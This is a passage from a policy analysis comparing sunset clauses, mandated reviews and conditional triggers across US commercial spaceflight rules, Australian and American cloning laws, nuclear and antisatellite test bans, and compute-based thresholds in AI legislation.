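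These numbers are too small to show much about the risk. NASA requires companies that carry its astronauts to design for no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. If the real risk on orbital flights were as high as 1 in 20, there would still be a nearly even chance of 15 flights without a disaster (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46). A regulator would need about 800 flights in a row without a loss to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below NASA's limit. A regulator that waits for accidents to show which rules it needs could therefore wait a very long time. It can learn faster from near misses and test data, but the companies hold most of that information.

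The 2014 crash was the only event that met the exception for serious injuries, so the FAA could have proposed a rule. It did not, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, did not recommend one. In 2015 Congress extended the learning period by eight years.

In the 2015 law, Congress told the FAA to report on the industry's voluntary safety standards and to propose indicators of readiness for regulation. In 2017 the FAA listed indicators including why people were flying, how large and complex the industry was, how safe it was, and whether companies reported safety problems to one another. It set no targets for them, to leave Congress "maximum flexibility". The RAND Corporation, a research institute, carried out an independent assessment required by the same law and judged in 2023 that the indicators were too vague to measure progress properly.

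RAND recommended that Congress let the learning period expire and give the FAA the money to do its job. It found no sign that the ban on rules had itself helped the industry develop standards. The FAA agreed that it was time to let the period expire, and suggested that standards were lagging partly because they had no rules to meet.

The companies disagreed. All the American operators that fly people sit on the FAA's advisory committee for commercial space, and all of them called the learning period crucial. The committee thought the industry would not be ready for regulation until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". A senior SpaceX executive warned that early rules might "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and hold back technologies that would make flights safer. Companies also doubted that the FAA had enough staff and feared it would make them reveal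 trade secrets.

The worry about freezing designs is serious because the vehicles differ widely and engineers are still changing them, but it applies mainly to rules that prescribe a design. The FAA planned to set safety outcomes and let companies choose how to meet them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that the FAA's space office had trouble filling its posts, but this staffing problem is a reason to fund the office. RAND found no quantifiable evidence for the fear about trade secrets. An end date also means little if, to meet the committee's own test of readiness, it has to wait for decades of routine flights.

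The companies have a strong commercial reason to avoid accidents, which would scare off customers. But RAND was concerned that newcomers may lack expertise and that companies may keep their mishaps secret for competitive reasons. Airlines can give the government safety data under special legal protection, but space companies have no equivalent. The learning period therefore gave each company time to learn from its own flights, but gave others little access to what it learned.

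The latest extension required no further reports. The FAA had expected its first rules to take about five years from April 2023, when it set up a group to advise on them. It cannot now propose these rules before 2028, so binding rules will probably come some years after that. Bills in the previous Congress would have pushed the date further, in one case to October 2031. The FAA can still make rules to protect the public. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed changes covering flight aborts and re-entry risks, with a wider licensing overhaul to follow in 2027.

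### Australia's cloning ban and the Lockhart review

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, which produces an embryo genetically almost identical to the cell's donor. Reproductive cloning would mean implanting a human embryo made this way in a womb, where it might grow into a child. In research cloning, scientists instead take stem cells from the embryo within days, which destroys it. Researchers hoped to use these cells, which can grow into any kind of tissue, to make replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would accept.

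In April 2002 Australia's prime minister, John Howard, and the state leaders agreed to ban human cloning and to allow research only on embryos left over from fertility treatment. Parliament put the agreement into two acts that December. The cloning ban passed without a recorded vote. The act on leftover embryos was contentious, and the parties gave their members a free vote, allowing them to ignore the party line. The House passed it by 99 votes to 33 and the Senate by 45 to 26.

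The last part of the Australian Government's *Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002* contained both a sunset clause and a duty to review the act. The sunset clause applied only to the restriction that limited destructive research to embryos created before 5 April 2002. That restriction lapsed on 5 April 2005, although Howard wanted to keep it, as LabOnline's *Clause lifting aids stem cell research* reported. The review was much broader, and *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008) explains that a single independent committee had to examine both acts in 2005.

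The government appointed that committee in June 2005 and made John Lockhart, a retired federal judge, its chair. The other members were a clinical ethicist, a specialist in law and ethics, a neurologist, a neuroscientist and the microbiologist Barry Marshall, who won a Nobel Prize that year. The committee received 1,035 written submissions and heard 109 people in person, according to Lockhart's letter to the minister, which a *News & Views item* (2005) reprinted. It delivered a unanimous report on 19 December.

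The report made 54 recommendations, which Parliament of Australia's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations* lists in full. The most important were these:

- Reproductive cloning should remain illegal, as should growing any human embryo outside the body for more than 14 days.
- Scientists should be able to create cloned embryos for research, under licence and within the 14-day limit.
- They should still not be able to create embryos for research by fertilising eggs with sperm, except for studies that stopped before the first cell division.
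- The licensing committee should be able to approve research outside the literal wording of the law but within its "tenor", if it reported each case to Parliament immediately.
- Because the field was moving fast, another review should follow three years after any new law.

Beran (2005) reported in *Lockhart review backs therapeutic cloning* that the review committee thought it important for Australia to remain a leader in ethically sound research.

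Because the timetable was fixed, the committee had the bad luck to do its work while research cloning looked much closer to success than it was. In May 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk had announced a major advance in obtaining stem cells from cloned human embryos. *Human Cloning* (Johnson and Williams 2006) records that on 23 December, four days after Lockhart reported, Hwang's university announced that he had fabricated most of the results. It rejected the rest within weeks. Parliament voted almost a year later, so members could take the fraud into account.

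### The free votes of 2006 and the second review

The law required a review but did not require anyone to act on it. In August 2006 Howard ruled out any change, saying, "The clear view of cabinet is the status quo". Just over a week later he reversed himself to head off a revolt by his own backbenchers (McKeown, Lundie and Woods, *Conscience Votes in the Federal Parliament since 1996*, 2008). He allowed a free vote, and Kay Patterson, a senator from his Liberal Party, introduced a bill based on the Lockhart report.

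The Senate passed the bill on 7 November by 34 votes to 32. Women in the Senate voted 20 to 4 in favour and men 28 to 14 against. The Australian House of Representatives' *Votes and Proceedings* (2006) show that the House backed it on 6 December by 82 votes to 62, then rejected a set of amendments and passed the bill without another recorded vote. Howard and the opposition leader, Kevin Rudd, voted no, although most House members of each of their parties voted yes. The states then had to pass matching laws, and Victoria and New South Wales had done so by the time McKeown and colleagues wrote.

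Licensed scientists could now create cloned human embryos and study them for up to 14 days. It remained illegal to grow a clone for longer or to implant one in a woman or an animal, according to the Parliament of Australia's comparison of the bill with the report. Parliament also accepted the recommendation for another review.

That review began in December 2010 under Peter Heerey, another former federal judge. The minister needed every state and territory to agree to the members, who included a Catholic priest, a leading immunologist and Loane Skene, Lockhart's deputy in 2005. The science had changed again by then, as researchers had found a way in 2007 to turn ordinary adult cells into cells that closely resembled embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. Opponents of research cloning argued that this removed its justification, especially as cloning had made little progress.

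In the *Report of the Independent Review* (2011), a majority of the committee supported keeping research cloning legal. The report added that the licensing body should take the lack of progress into account. The law already required that body to consider whether researchers could reasonably achieve the same advance by other means, so it can restrict the practice further as alternatives improve, without a new act of Parliament. The report made 33 recommendations and proposed no change to the law's basic structure.

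The public took much less interest this time. The committee received 264 submissions, about a quarter of the number in 2005. It proposed a review every five years, but the Australian Government's July 2014 text of the act still listed only the original review and one further one.

### The American cloning ban that Congress did not pass

The United States considered combining an expiry date with a mandatory review in a law on human cloning. After the news about Dolly, President Bill Clinton asked his National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice, and it reported about three months later. *Recommendations of the Commission* (National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1997) called for a federal ban on creating a child by cloning, with a sunset clause of three to five years. Before the ban expired, an expert body would report on the science and on the ethical questions "in light of public understandings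 at that time".

The sunset clause followed from the limits of the commissioners' agreement. They all thought cloning a child was then too dangerous for the child, but they disagreed on whether it would still be wrong if it became safe. They called time "an ally in this regard" because they thought a few years of animal experiments and public debate would help.

Clinton sent Congress a bill on 9 June. In *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, Clinton (1997) explained that Congress would look at the issue again after five years and that the commission would report six months before that. A White House Domestic Policy Council file listed the sunset clause among the bill's strengths because opinion had changed about heart transplants and test-tube babies. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation then called RAFI, objected that "A five year ban is no ban at all". It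 predicted that the ban would end around when commercial cloning became possible, and that Clinton would leave the moral decision to a successor.

Congress considered both permanent and temporary bans on human cloning but had passed neither by July 2006. Interest rose in January 1998, when Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, said he would clone a human being, and members introduced bills of both kinds. In February the Senate refused to take up one of them by a vote of 42 to 54, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00010*; supporters needed 60 votes. Medical organisations, biotechnology companies and many scientists had opposed the legislation. The House passed broad bans in 2001 and 2003, the second by 241 votes to 155 according to ProPublica's *House Vote 39*, but both stalled in the Senate.

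Hardly anyone in these debates defended reproductive cloning. The dispute was over research cloning, which the House bills would also have banned. A sunset clause could do little to resolve it, because people who believe that destroying an embryo is killing would not accept research cloning even for five years, and scientists did not want to lose five years of work. Time limits did appeal to some people between these two positions. In 2002 a new presidential council voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning, after two members with no ethical objection to the research decided that the country needed more time to discuss it. Congress did not adopt that proposal either.

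One federal restriction did last, although it expired every year. Since 1996 Congress had attached a clause to the annual health budget that banned federal funding for research in which human embryos are created or destroyed. By 2006 Congress had renewed it ten times with almost no change in wording. Some states passed cloning bans with end dates. Louisiana's lapsed in July 2003, and Rhode Island's was due to end in 2010.

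### How much the device explains

The two cases partly support the view that a review leads to a considered decision, while an expiry date is simply replaced by a later one. At each deadline, the question before Congress was how much longer the learning period should last. Congress could have allowed rules for orbital flights only, or made companies share their accident data in return for more time, but the extensions since 2023 did neither. The Lockhart committee went through the Australian law part by part, so it could advise Parliament to keep one ban and relax another. Its recommendations were specific enough for a senator to turn into a bill.

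The expiry date also put supporters of regulation at a disadvantage, even though inaction favoured the FAA and Congress often fails to act. RAND and the FAA wanted Congress to do nothing, so their allies had no bill to introduce and no vote to win. The industry needed a new law each time, which gave it a specific request to attach to any bill moving through Congress. A one-line extension was easy to pass because few members objected to it.

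The politics of the two subjects probably mattered more. Crewed spaceflight involves a handful of companies with a great deal at stake, and NASA depends on private companies to carry its astronauts. The few passengers have agreed in writing to the risk, and nobody has campaigned on their behalf. The cloning debate involved churches, patients and scientists, and many members of parliament had strong convictions. No Australian leader could have settled it with a line in a budget bill. The free vote also mattered, because members without party instructions had more reason to rely on a committee that had already heard the evidence.

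Two further comparisons support this view. Australia held the same kind of review in 2011, when public interest had fallen, and little changed. The United States also considered human cloning but could not pass any ban, temporary or permanent. Even in 2006, Australia's review guaranteed only a report, and Parliament voted because backbenchers threatened to rebel.

An expert report also makes less difference than the Australian case alone suggests. In its 2015 space law, Congress in effect adopted the design that the bioethics commission had recommended for cloning, by requiring an independent assessment ten months before the learning period ended. RAND delivered it four months late, in April 2023, but Congress still had almost half a year to consider the advice. Congress extended the learning period anyway, and by the end of 2024 it had moved the end date to 2028.

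## Weapons tests banned only while rivals abstain

The laws on surveillance, spaceflight and cloning came up for reconsideration on dates legislators had chosen. Congress has also passed weapons-test bans that depend on how another country behaves. These bans use a rival-conduct trigger, a conditional trigger set off by something a foreign state does.

The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment of 1992 stopped American nuclear tests for nine months. It allowed a few over the next three years and banned them from October 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban, but the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. In the 1980s a similar law banned American tests of an anti-satellite weapon unless the Soviet Union carried out a new test of its own. The Soviet Union did not, and the United States eventually cancelled the weapon.

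### The nuclear test law of 1992

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in October 1990 and France in April 1992 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Russia continued the halt after the Soviet collapse. Many members of Congress wanted the United States to respond by halting its own tests, which would also have stopped British tests because Britain used the American site in Nevada.

President George H. W. Bush opposed the ban. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* argued that a halt would delay safety improvements and leave the government unable to check that its weapons still worked. Supporters attached the ban to the annual energy and water budget bill. The Senate backed the ban 68 to 26 in August but only 55 to 40 in September, too few votes to override a veto. Bush signed the bill anyway, on 2 October. It also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas,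 a state he needed to win in November, and a senior Republican quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill* said this made a veto politically untenable.

The testing rules in the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) had three stages:

1. Until 1 July 1993, the United States could not test at all.
2. From then until the end of September 1996, it could carry out up to 15 tests, with no more than five in any reporting period. The president first had to send Congress a report explaining the tests and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to stop them. Most tests had to involve weapons with modern safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident. In each period, one test could check the reliability of another type of weapon, and one could be British.
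3. After 30 September 1996, it could not test underground "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". If that happened, the prohibition was lifted. (A 1963 treaty already ruled out tests above ground.)

The third stage is a single sentence that does not specify how large an explosion counts as a test, who decides that a test has happened, or whether the ban returns if the foreign state stops testing. The drafters did assign decisions in the second stage. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that the test was vital to national security, and Congress had 60 days to object.

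### From "Russia" to "a foreign state"

Earlier versions had named the rival. In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to nuclear testing. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*, the halt would have ended early only if the president certified that a former Soviet republic had tested.

Contemporary accounts of the Senate's August version disagree about its trigger. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* (1992) described it as a test by the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics. A US government news bulletin, *Congressional Report, Monday, September 21* (1992), mentioned only Russia, while the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* referred to "Russia or any other country". Even after Congress passed the final text, the Los Angeles Times'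 *The House* said the ban depended on the former Soviet republics.

Thomas Graham, then the chief lawyer of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which negotiated arms treaties for the United States, explains the change in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium*. By his account, early drafts named Russia, and the sponsors broadened the wording as a concession to the White House. The White House hoped that China would test after the United States had used up its 15 permitted tests, because that would free the United States from the ban.

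The concession made the ban much easier to lift. Suppose for illustration that each country able to test has a 5 percent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. A ban that depends on one country not testing has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), compared with about 5 percent for a ban that depends on six (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). The broader wording also meant that the trigger no longer matched the reason for it. Washington might have learned something about its main nuclear competitor from a Russian test, but under the final text a test by any state would lift the ban.

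Bush disliked the trigger for a different reason. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, he complained that it would make American testing "dependent on actions by another country" instead of on the United States' own security needs.

### The 15 tests that Clinton gave up

In the spring of 1993, with the nine-month halt about to end, Bill Clinton's new administration had to decide whether to carry out the 15 tests. Graham, by then acting head of the arms control agency, reports that at first every other national security agency wanted to. The secretaries of state and defence argued that the 1992 political deal had been for 15 tests.

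Graham argued that the tests had little purpose, since they were mainly meant to try out new safety devices that would have cost about $6 billion and that the military did not want to buy. He also thought that American tests would lead Russia and France to resume theirs, which could wreck the effort to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995. Most countries had promised in that treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many of them regarded an end to testing as part of the bargain.

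The new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, asked for two weeks to study the question. She brought two laboratory experts to the next meeting, who said the weapons would stay safe and reliable for at least ten years even if the government did nothing. O'Leary and the White House science adviser sided with Graham. On 3 July Clinton extended the halt, as long as no other nation tested.

That condition failed almost at once. By early September American intelligence was certain that China was about to test, and officials met to discuss whether to go ahead with the 15 tests. According to Graham, Defence Secretary Les Aspin said, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" Everyone agreed. China tested the following month, but the United States did not. Bush had made much the same argument a year earlier, to oppose the ban.

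Graham took part in this argument and won it, so he may overstate his own role. But his account shows how the 1992 law made the halt easier to continue. Under the law's second stage, tests could resume only if the president sent Congress a report. Clinton could therefore continue the halt by doing nothing, while supporters of testing had to persuade him to act. If Congress had not stopped the programme in 1992, Graham would have had to persuade a president to interrupt it, which would have been harder.

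### The Kyl-Reid amendment

By June 1996 negotiators in Geneva were close to finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. They had set themselves a deadline of 28 June, three months before the third stage of the American law was due to begin.

Senators Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, and Harry Reid, a Democrat from Nevada, proposed letting the president keep ordering tests until the treaty took effect. The president would first have to report to Congress, which would have 90 days to object. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996) contains the full Senate debate on the proposal from 26 June.

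Kyl thought the trigger made no sense because a French or Chinese test would have no bearing on whether the United States needed to test an ageing weapon to find out if it was still safe. He also thought the trigger allowed too much, since after a single Chinese test the president could order any number of American ones without telling Congress why.

Kyl's third argument concerned the period before the treaty took effect. Clinton had said that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if an essential weapon could no longer be certified as safe and reliable without a test. But American law would forbid that test until the treaty took effect. Kyl asked what would happen if this took ten or fifteen years, and three decades later the treaty has still not taken effect.

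Opponents said little in defence of the trigger and focused on the timing. The Clinton administration warned that other governments might suspect the United States of planning a round of tests after the treaty was signed. Kyl offered to postpone the vote until after the Geneva deadline, but his opponents did not accept. Senator Carl Levin added that the promised check by Congress was weak, because a president who wanted to test would veto any resolution against testing.

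On the gap, the National Security Council replied that preparing a test would take at least a year, which would give Congress time to change the law. This answers most of Kyl's worry about an emergency, since the president could not have tested quickly under Kyl's amendment either. It depends on Congress acting in time, but members would probably treat a faulty warhead as more urgent than most business.

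The Senate set the amendment aside by 53 votes to 45. Senator James Exon, who helped write the 1992 law, had said during the debate that the only effect of its third stage was that the United States would not be the first to test after 30 September.

### Why the United States did not test after 1998

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed about two weeks later. The American test ban ended automatically with the first Indian explosion, without requiring a finding or a vote in Congress. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017.

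The United States could therefore have tested lawfully for most of the period since 1996. Several other things explain why it did not.

The U.S. halt on nuclear testing rests partly on presidential policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), successive presidents kept up a voluntary halt, and both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration reaffirmed it in their nuclear policy reviews. A president can drop such a policy without asking Congress to repeal a law.

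The government also had little technical need to test. It had carried out 1,054 tests by 1992, far more than any other country. Since then it has studied its weapons with computer models and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but don't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. It had done 34 of these experiments by May 2024. That August the head of the agency that maintains the weapons said there were "no technical reasons" to resume explosive tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, has argued that a new round would mainly benefit Russia and China. They have tested less and have weaker computer models, so they would have more to learn.

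A test would also be slow and expensive to prepare. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order, but it has had no separate budget for staying ready since 2010. Safety and environmental rules would cause most of the delay. According to the official stockpile plan, a president could waive legal restrictions by declaring a national emergency, so even a ban still in force might not have stopped a determined president.

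The test ban treaty has probably had some influence, although it is not in force. Clinton signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and only 35 of them had ratifications in place in December 2025. Russia withdrew its own in 2023. Levin argued in 1996 that a country that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose while waiting for it to take effect. This obligation is weak, and a president could escape it by renouncing the signature.

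The law had its clearest effect in 1992, when the Bush administration wanted to keep testing and the nine-month halt stopped it. The ban was fully in force between October 1996 and May 1998, but it probably prevented no tests, because the Clinton administration had no plans to conduct any. Since May 1998 the law has placed no legal limit on underground tests.

### A lifted ban that stayed in the statute book

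Congress never repealed or fixed the ban, though it changed the provision twice after the Indian and Pakistani tests. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2018) shows that in 2003 Congress moved the sentence to section 2530 of title 50, the part of the federal code on war and national defence. In 2013 it rewrote the section but kept the trigger word for word.

A defence law of 18 December 2025 repealed section 2530 and moved its provision to section 6121 of title 10, which covers the armed forces (note in U.S. Code, *Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). The new section keeps the date of 30 September 1996 and the exception for a test by "a foreign state" (U.S. Code, *Testing of nuclear weapons*, 2025).

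The exception that allowed tests to resume was 33 years old by 2025, and India had already met its condition by testing. A week before the law passed, however, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would end the moratorium and allow tests to resume because of North Korea's explosions.

A lawyer could argue that the new section must require a new foreign test, because Congress cannot have meant to pass a ban in 2025 that was void from the start. This argument is difficult to make because "after this date" still refers to 1996. Congress was also moving a whole body of nuclear weapons law from one title to another. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) kept existing orders and decisions under that law in effect, which suggests that Congress meant to reorganise the rules without changing them.

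The U.S. Senate's *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act*, a bill of November 2025, would reset the trigger so that only a foreign explosive test after the bill became law would count. It would also require Congress to approve American tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* takes up Kyl's old complaint that foreign tests are the wrong criterion. It proposes new checks on the president so that the United States would resume testing only for technical reasons.

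### Accusations of secret tests

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. In a television interview soon afterwards, he said he did not want the United States to be the only country that did not test. He did not make clear in either statement what kind of test he meant, and in mid-December the Congressional Research Service still could not tell whether or how policy would change.

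Only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon in this century, so President Trump's reasoning depended on other countries testing in secret. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, backed him, pointing to earlier American claims about Russia and China. Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the CIA had concluded that both countries had carried out "super-critical" tests. But Vice Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's nominee to command the country's nuclear forces, told senators that neither had conducted a nuclear explosive test. China's foreign ministry denied the accusation and said China was keeping to its moratorium.

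The disagreement is partly about definitions. The United States reads the test ban treaty as setting a "zero-yield" standard, under which any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction counts as a test, however small. According to a National Academies study, Russia and China might read the treaty as allowing very small nuclear releases. The State Department has reported since 2019 that Russia has carried out experiments above zero yield. Its main complaint about China in the 2025 report was a lack of transparency. An August version of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) also mentions signs that China was preparing to use its Lop Nur test site year-round. But a busy test site could be hosting permitted experiments, and the United States runs a busy site too.

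American officials have not always accepted the zero-yield standard either. Graham recalls that in 1993 they agreed to support a complete ban except for experiments releasing no more energy than four pounds of explosive. The United States had carried out such experiments during an earlier testing halt, from 1958 to 1961. The 1992 law does not define "nuclear test". Senator Dirk Kempthorne pointed out in the 1996 debate that American law and the draft treaty differed on what the term covered, and Congress did not fix this in any of its later revisions.

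Even with an agreed definition, very small tests are hard to detect. The treaty's monitoring organisation runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations, which it says can detect explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more. A release equal to four pounds of TNT is more than 200,000 times smaller. A country can also muffle a larger explosion through what seismologists call decoupling, which means setting it off in a big underground cavity so that less of the shock passes into the rock.

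In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of muffling a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 to hide it. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China rejected the charge, and the monitoring organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The network could miss a muffled explosion of that size, so this does not rule out a test. But outsiders could not confirm the accusation without seeing the evidence behind it.

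In October 2023 the United States set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a tunnel at the Nevada site. Scientists recorded the shock waves and escaping gases to improve the models they use to recognise small underground nuclear explosions. Such experiments can narrow the range of tests that a country could hide, but they can't settle whether a four-pound release should count.

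None of these accusations matters under current American law, because the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 lifted the ban. If the final 1992 text had named only Russia, the ban would have remained in force after those tests and all of North Korea's. But since 2019 a president who wanted to test could have cited the State Department's report on Russia and declared the ban lifted. Opponents could have replied that such small experiments were not nuclear tests, and the law would have provided no way to settle the dispute. The 2025 Senate bill might have the same problem, because it refers to an "explosive nuclear test", a term on which Cotton and Correll could already disagree.

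President Vladimir Putin warned in October 2025 that Russia would test if any other country did, and after Trump's announcement he asked officials for proposals on preparing for tests. An American test in response to a disputed Russian experiment would therefore give Russia a clear reason to resume full-scale testing.

### The ban on antisatellite tests

Congress had written a more precise trigger seven years before the nuclear test law. In the early 1980s the US Air Force was developing a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at satellites in low orbit. The Soviet Union already had a weapon that went into orbit, approached its target and exploded, and had last tested it in June 1982. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put antisatellite weapons into space as long as other countries also held back.

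At first, Congress left the decision largely to the president. Laws passed in 1983 and 1984 barred the Air Force from testing the missile against an object in space until the president certified, among other things, that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with Moscow. President Ronald Reagan made the certification in August 1985. On 13 September a missile launched from an F-15 destroyed an old American research satellite.

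That December Congress tied the ban to Soviet conduct instead. The Air Force could not spend money on another test against an object in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had carried out a new one with a "dedicated" antisatellite weapon. Congress later renewed the restriction.

Reagan could meet the first condition by describing his own government's intentions, but the second required a new Soviet test in orbit. Earlier Soviet tests could not lift the ban, and a false claim about a new one would have been hard to sustain because several countries track satellites with radar and telescopes. The word "dedicated" prevented arguments over Soviet lasers and missile-defence rockets that might have been able to damage a satellite but had another main purpose. But it also meant that the Soviet Union could go on developing them without releasing the United States from its ban.

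The Soviet Union did not test its interceptor against a target again, and Reagan never made the second finding. The Air Force flew its missile twice more in 1986, aiming at the infrared light of stars, which the ban allowed. The administration cancelled the programme in 1988. By then the estimated cost had risen from about $500 million to more than $5 billion, and the Air Force had lost much of its enthusiasm. The ban was one cause, because it kept the Air Force from proving that the weapon worked reliably while the cost was rising. It is therefore more likely than the third stage of the nuclear law to have changed the outcome.

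### The escalator clause of 1936

An older agreement, the Second London Naval Treaty, had an "escalator clause" that let its members exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did so first. The United States, Britain and France signed it in March 1936, two months after Japan had walked out of the negotiations, and agreed to build no battleship larger than 35,000 tons. They had to notify and consult one another before using the clause to exceed a limit.

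Japan kept its shipyards secret. In February 1938 the three governments asked it to confirm that it was not building battleships above the limit, and Japan refused to answer. They treated the refusal as enough reason to use the clause, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building even larger ships than they suspected. It had already begun work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

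The three governments asked Japan for an assurance so that secrecy would count against it and they would not have to prove what was in its shipyards. This works less well against a rival that is willing to deny everything, as China did in 2025 and 2026. The clause was also less drastic than the nuclear trigger of 1992, under which a single foreign test removed the whole American ban. The naval powers instead moved to a higher limit and kept it until the Second World War.

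## Capability thresholds in AI law and who may change them

The weapons-test bans depended on events that a rival could hide and that governments defined differently. Domestic laws on AI have a similar problem, because their duties are meant to begin when a model becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, which nobody can measure directly. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have therefore adopted thresholds based on the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the three states.

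Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a threshold set at a fixed number of calculations gradually stops covering models it was meant to cover. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. In the three states, changing the threshold almost certainly requires a vote of the legislature.

### Why the laws count calculations

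A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one.

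Models trained with more compute can generally do more, but lawmakers also had practical reasons for basing thresholds on compute. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the department that reviews the law's definitions should look for thresholds that are simple, that let developers tell before training whether the law will cover them, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two conditions well, because a company has to reserve its chips long before a large training run. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the EU act relies on this planning, and that providers are expected to notify regulators within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. Compute meets the third condition less well, because outsiders can estimate it from a company's chips and running time, but the exact count is in the company's own records.

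Testing a model's capabilities directly requires a finished model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it. The California legislature wrote that it wanted to follow the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The EU and the states give the compute threshold different legal weight. Under the EU act, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" has "systemic risk", and its provider has extra safety duties. *Article 51*, from the European Commission's online guide to the act, shows that training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of such capabilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a provider can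 contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

The three states' laws use the amount of computation used in training to define which models they cover. California's law covers a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but not one trained with 9 × 10^25, regardless of how dangerous either proves to be.

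### How better methods erode a fixed number

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years (10^26 ÷ 27), which is below both thresholds.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The table applies these rates to an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP.

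| Rate of improvement | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Halving every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| Threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Halving every 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

The central estimate is close to the threefold assumption, but the range matters to a legislator. The EU threshold would still cover the model after three years at the slow end, but would stop covering it in less than a year and a half at the fast end. The data stop in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The rate since then could be quite different.

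The leading companies will mostly stay above the threshold, because they use better methods to build more capable models and keep their training runs large. Developers a few years behind will fall below it, because they can now match an older frontier model with smaller training runs. If that older model was dangerous, theirs may be too. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

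The number of models above each threshold is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A regulator who wanted to watch a few exceptional models would have a long list and might struggle to pick out the ones that matter most. A fixed threshold can cover models that don't need scrutiny while missing others that do.

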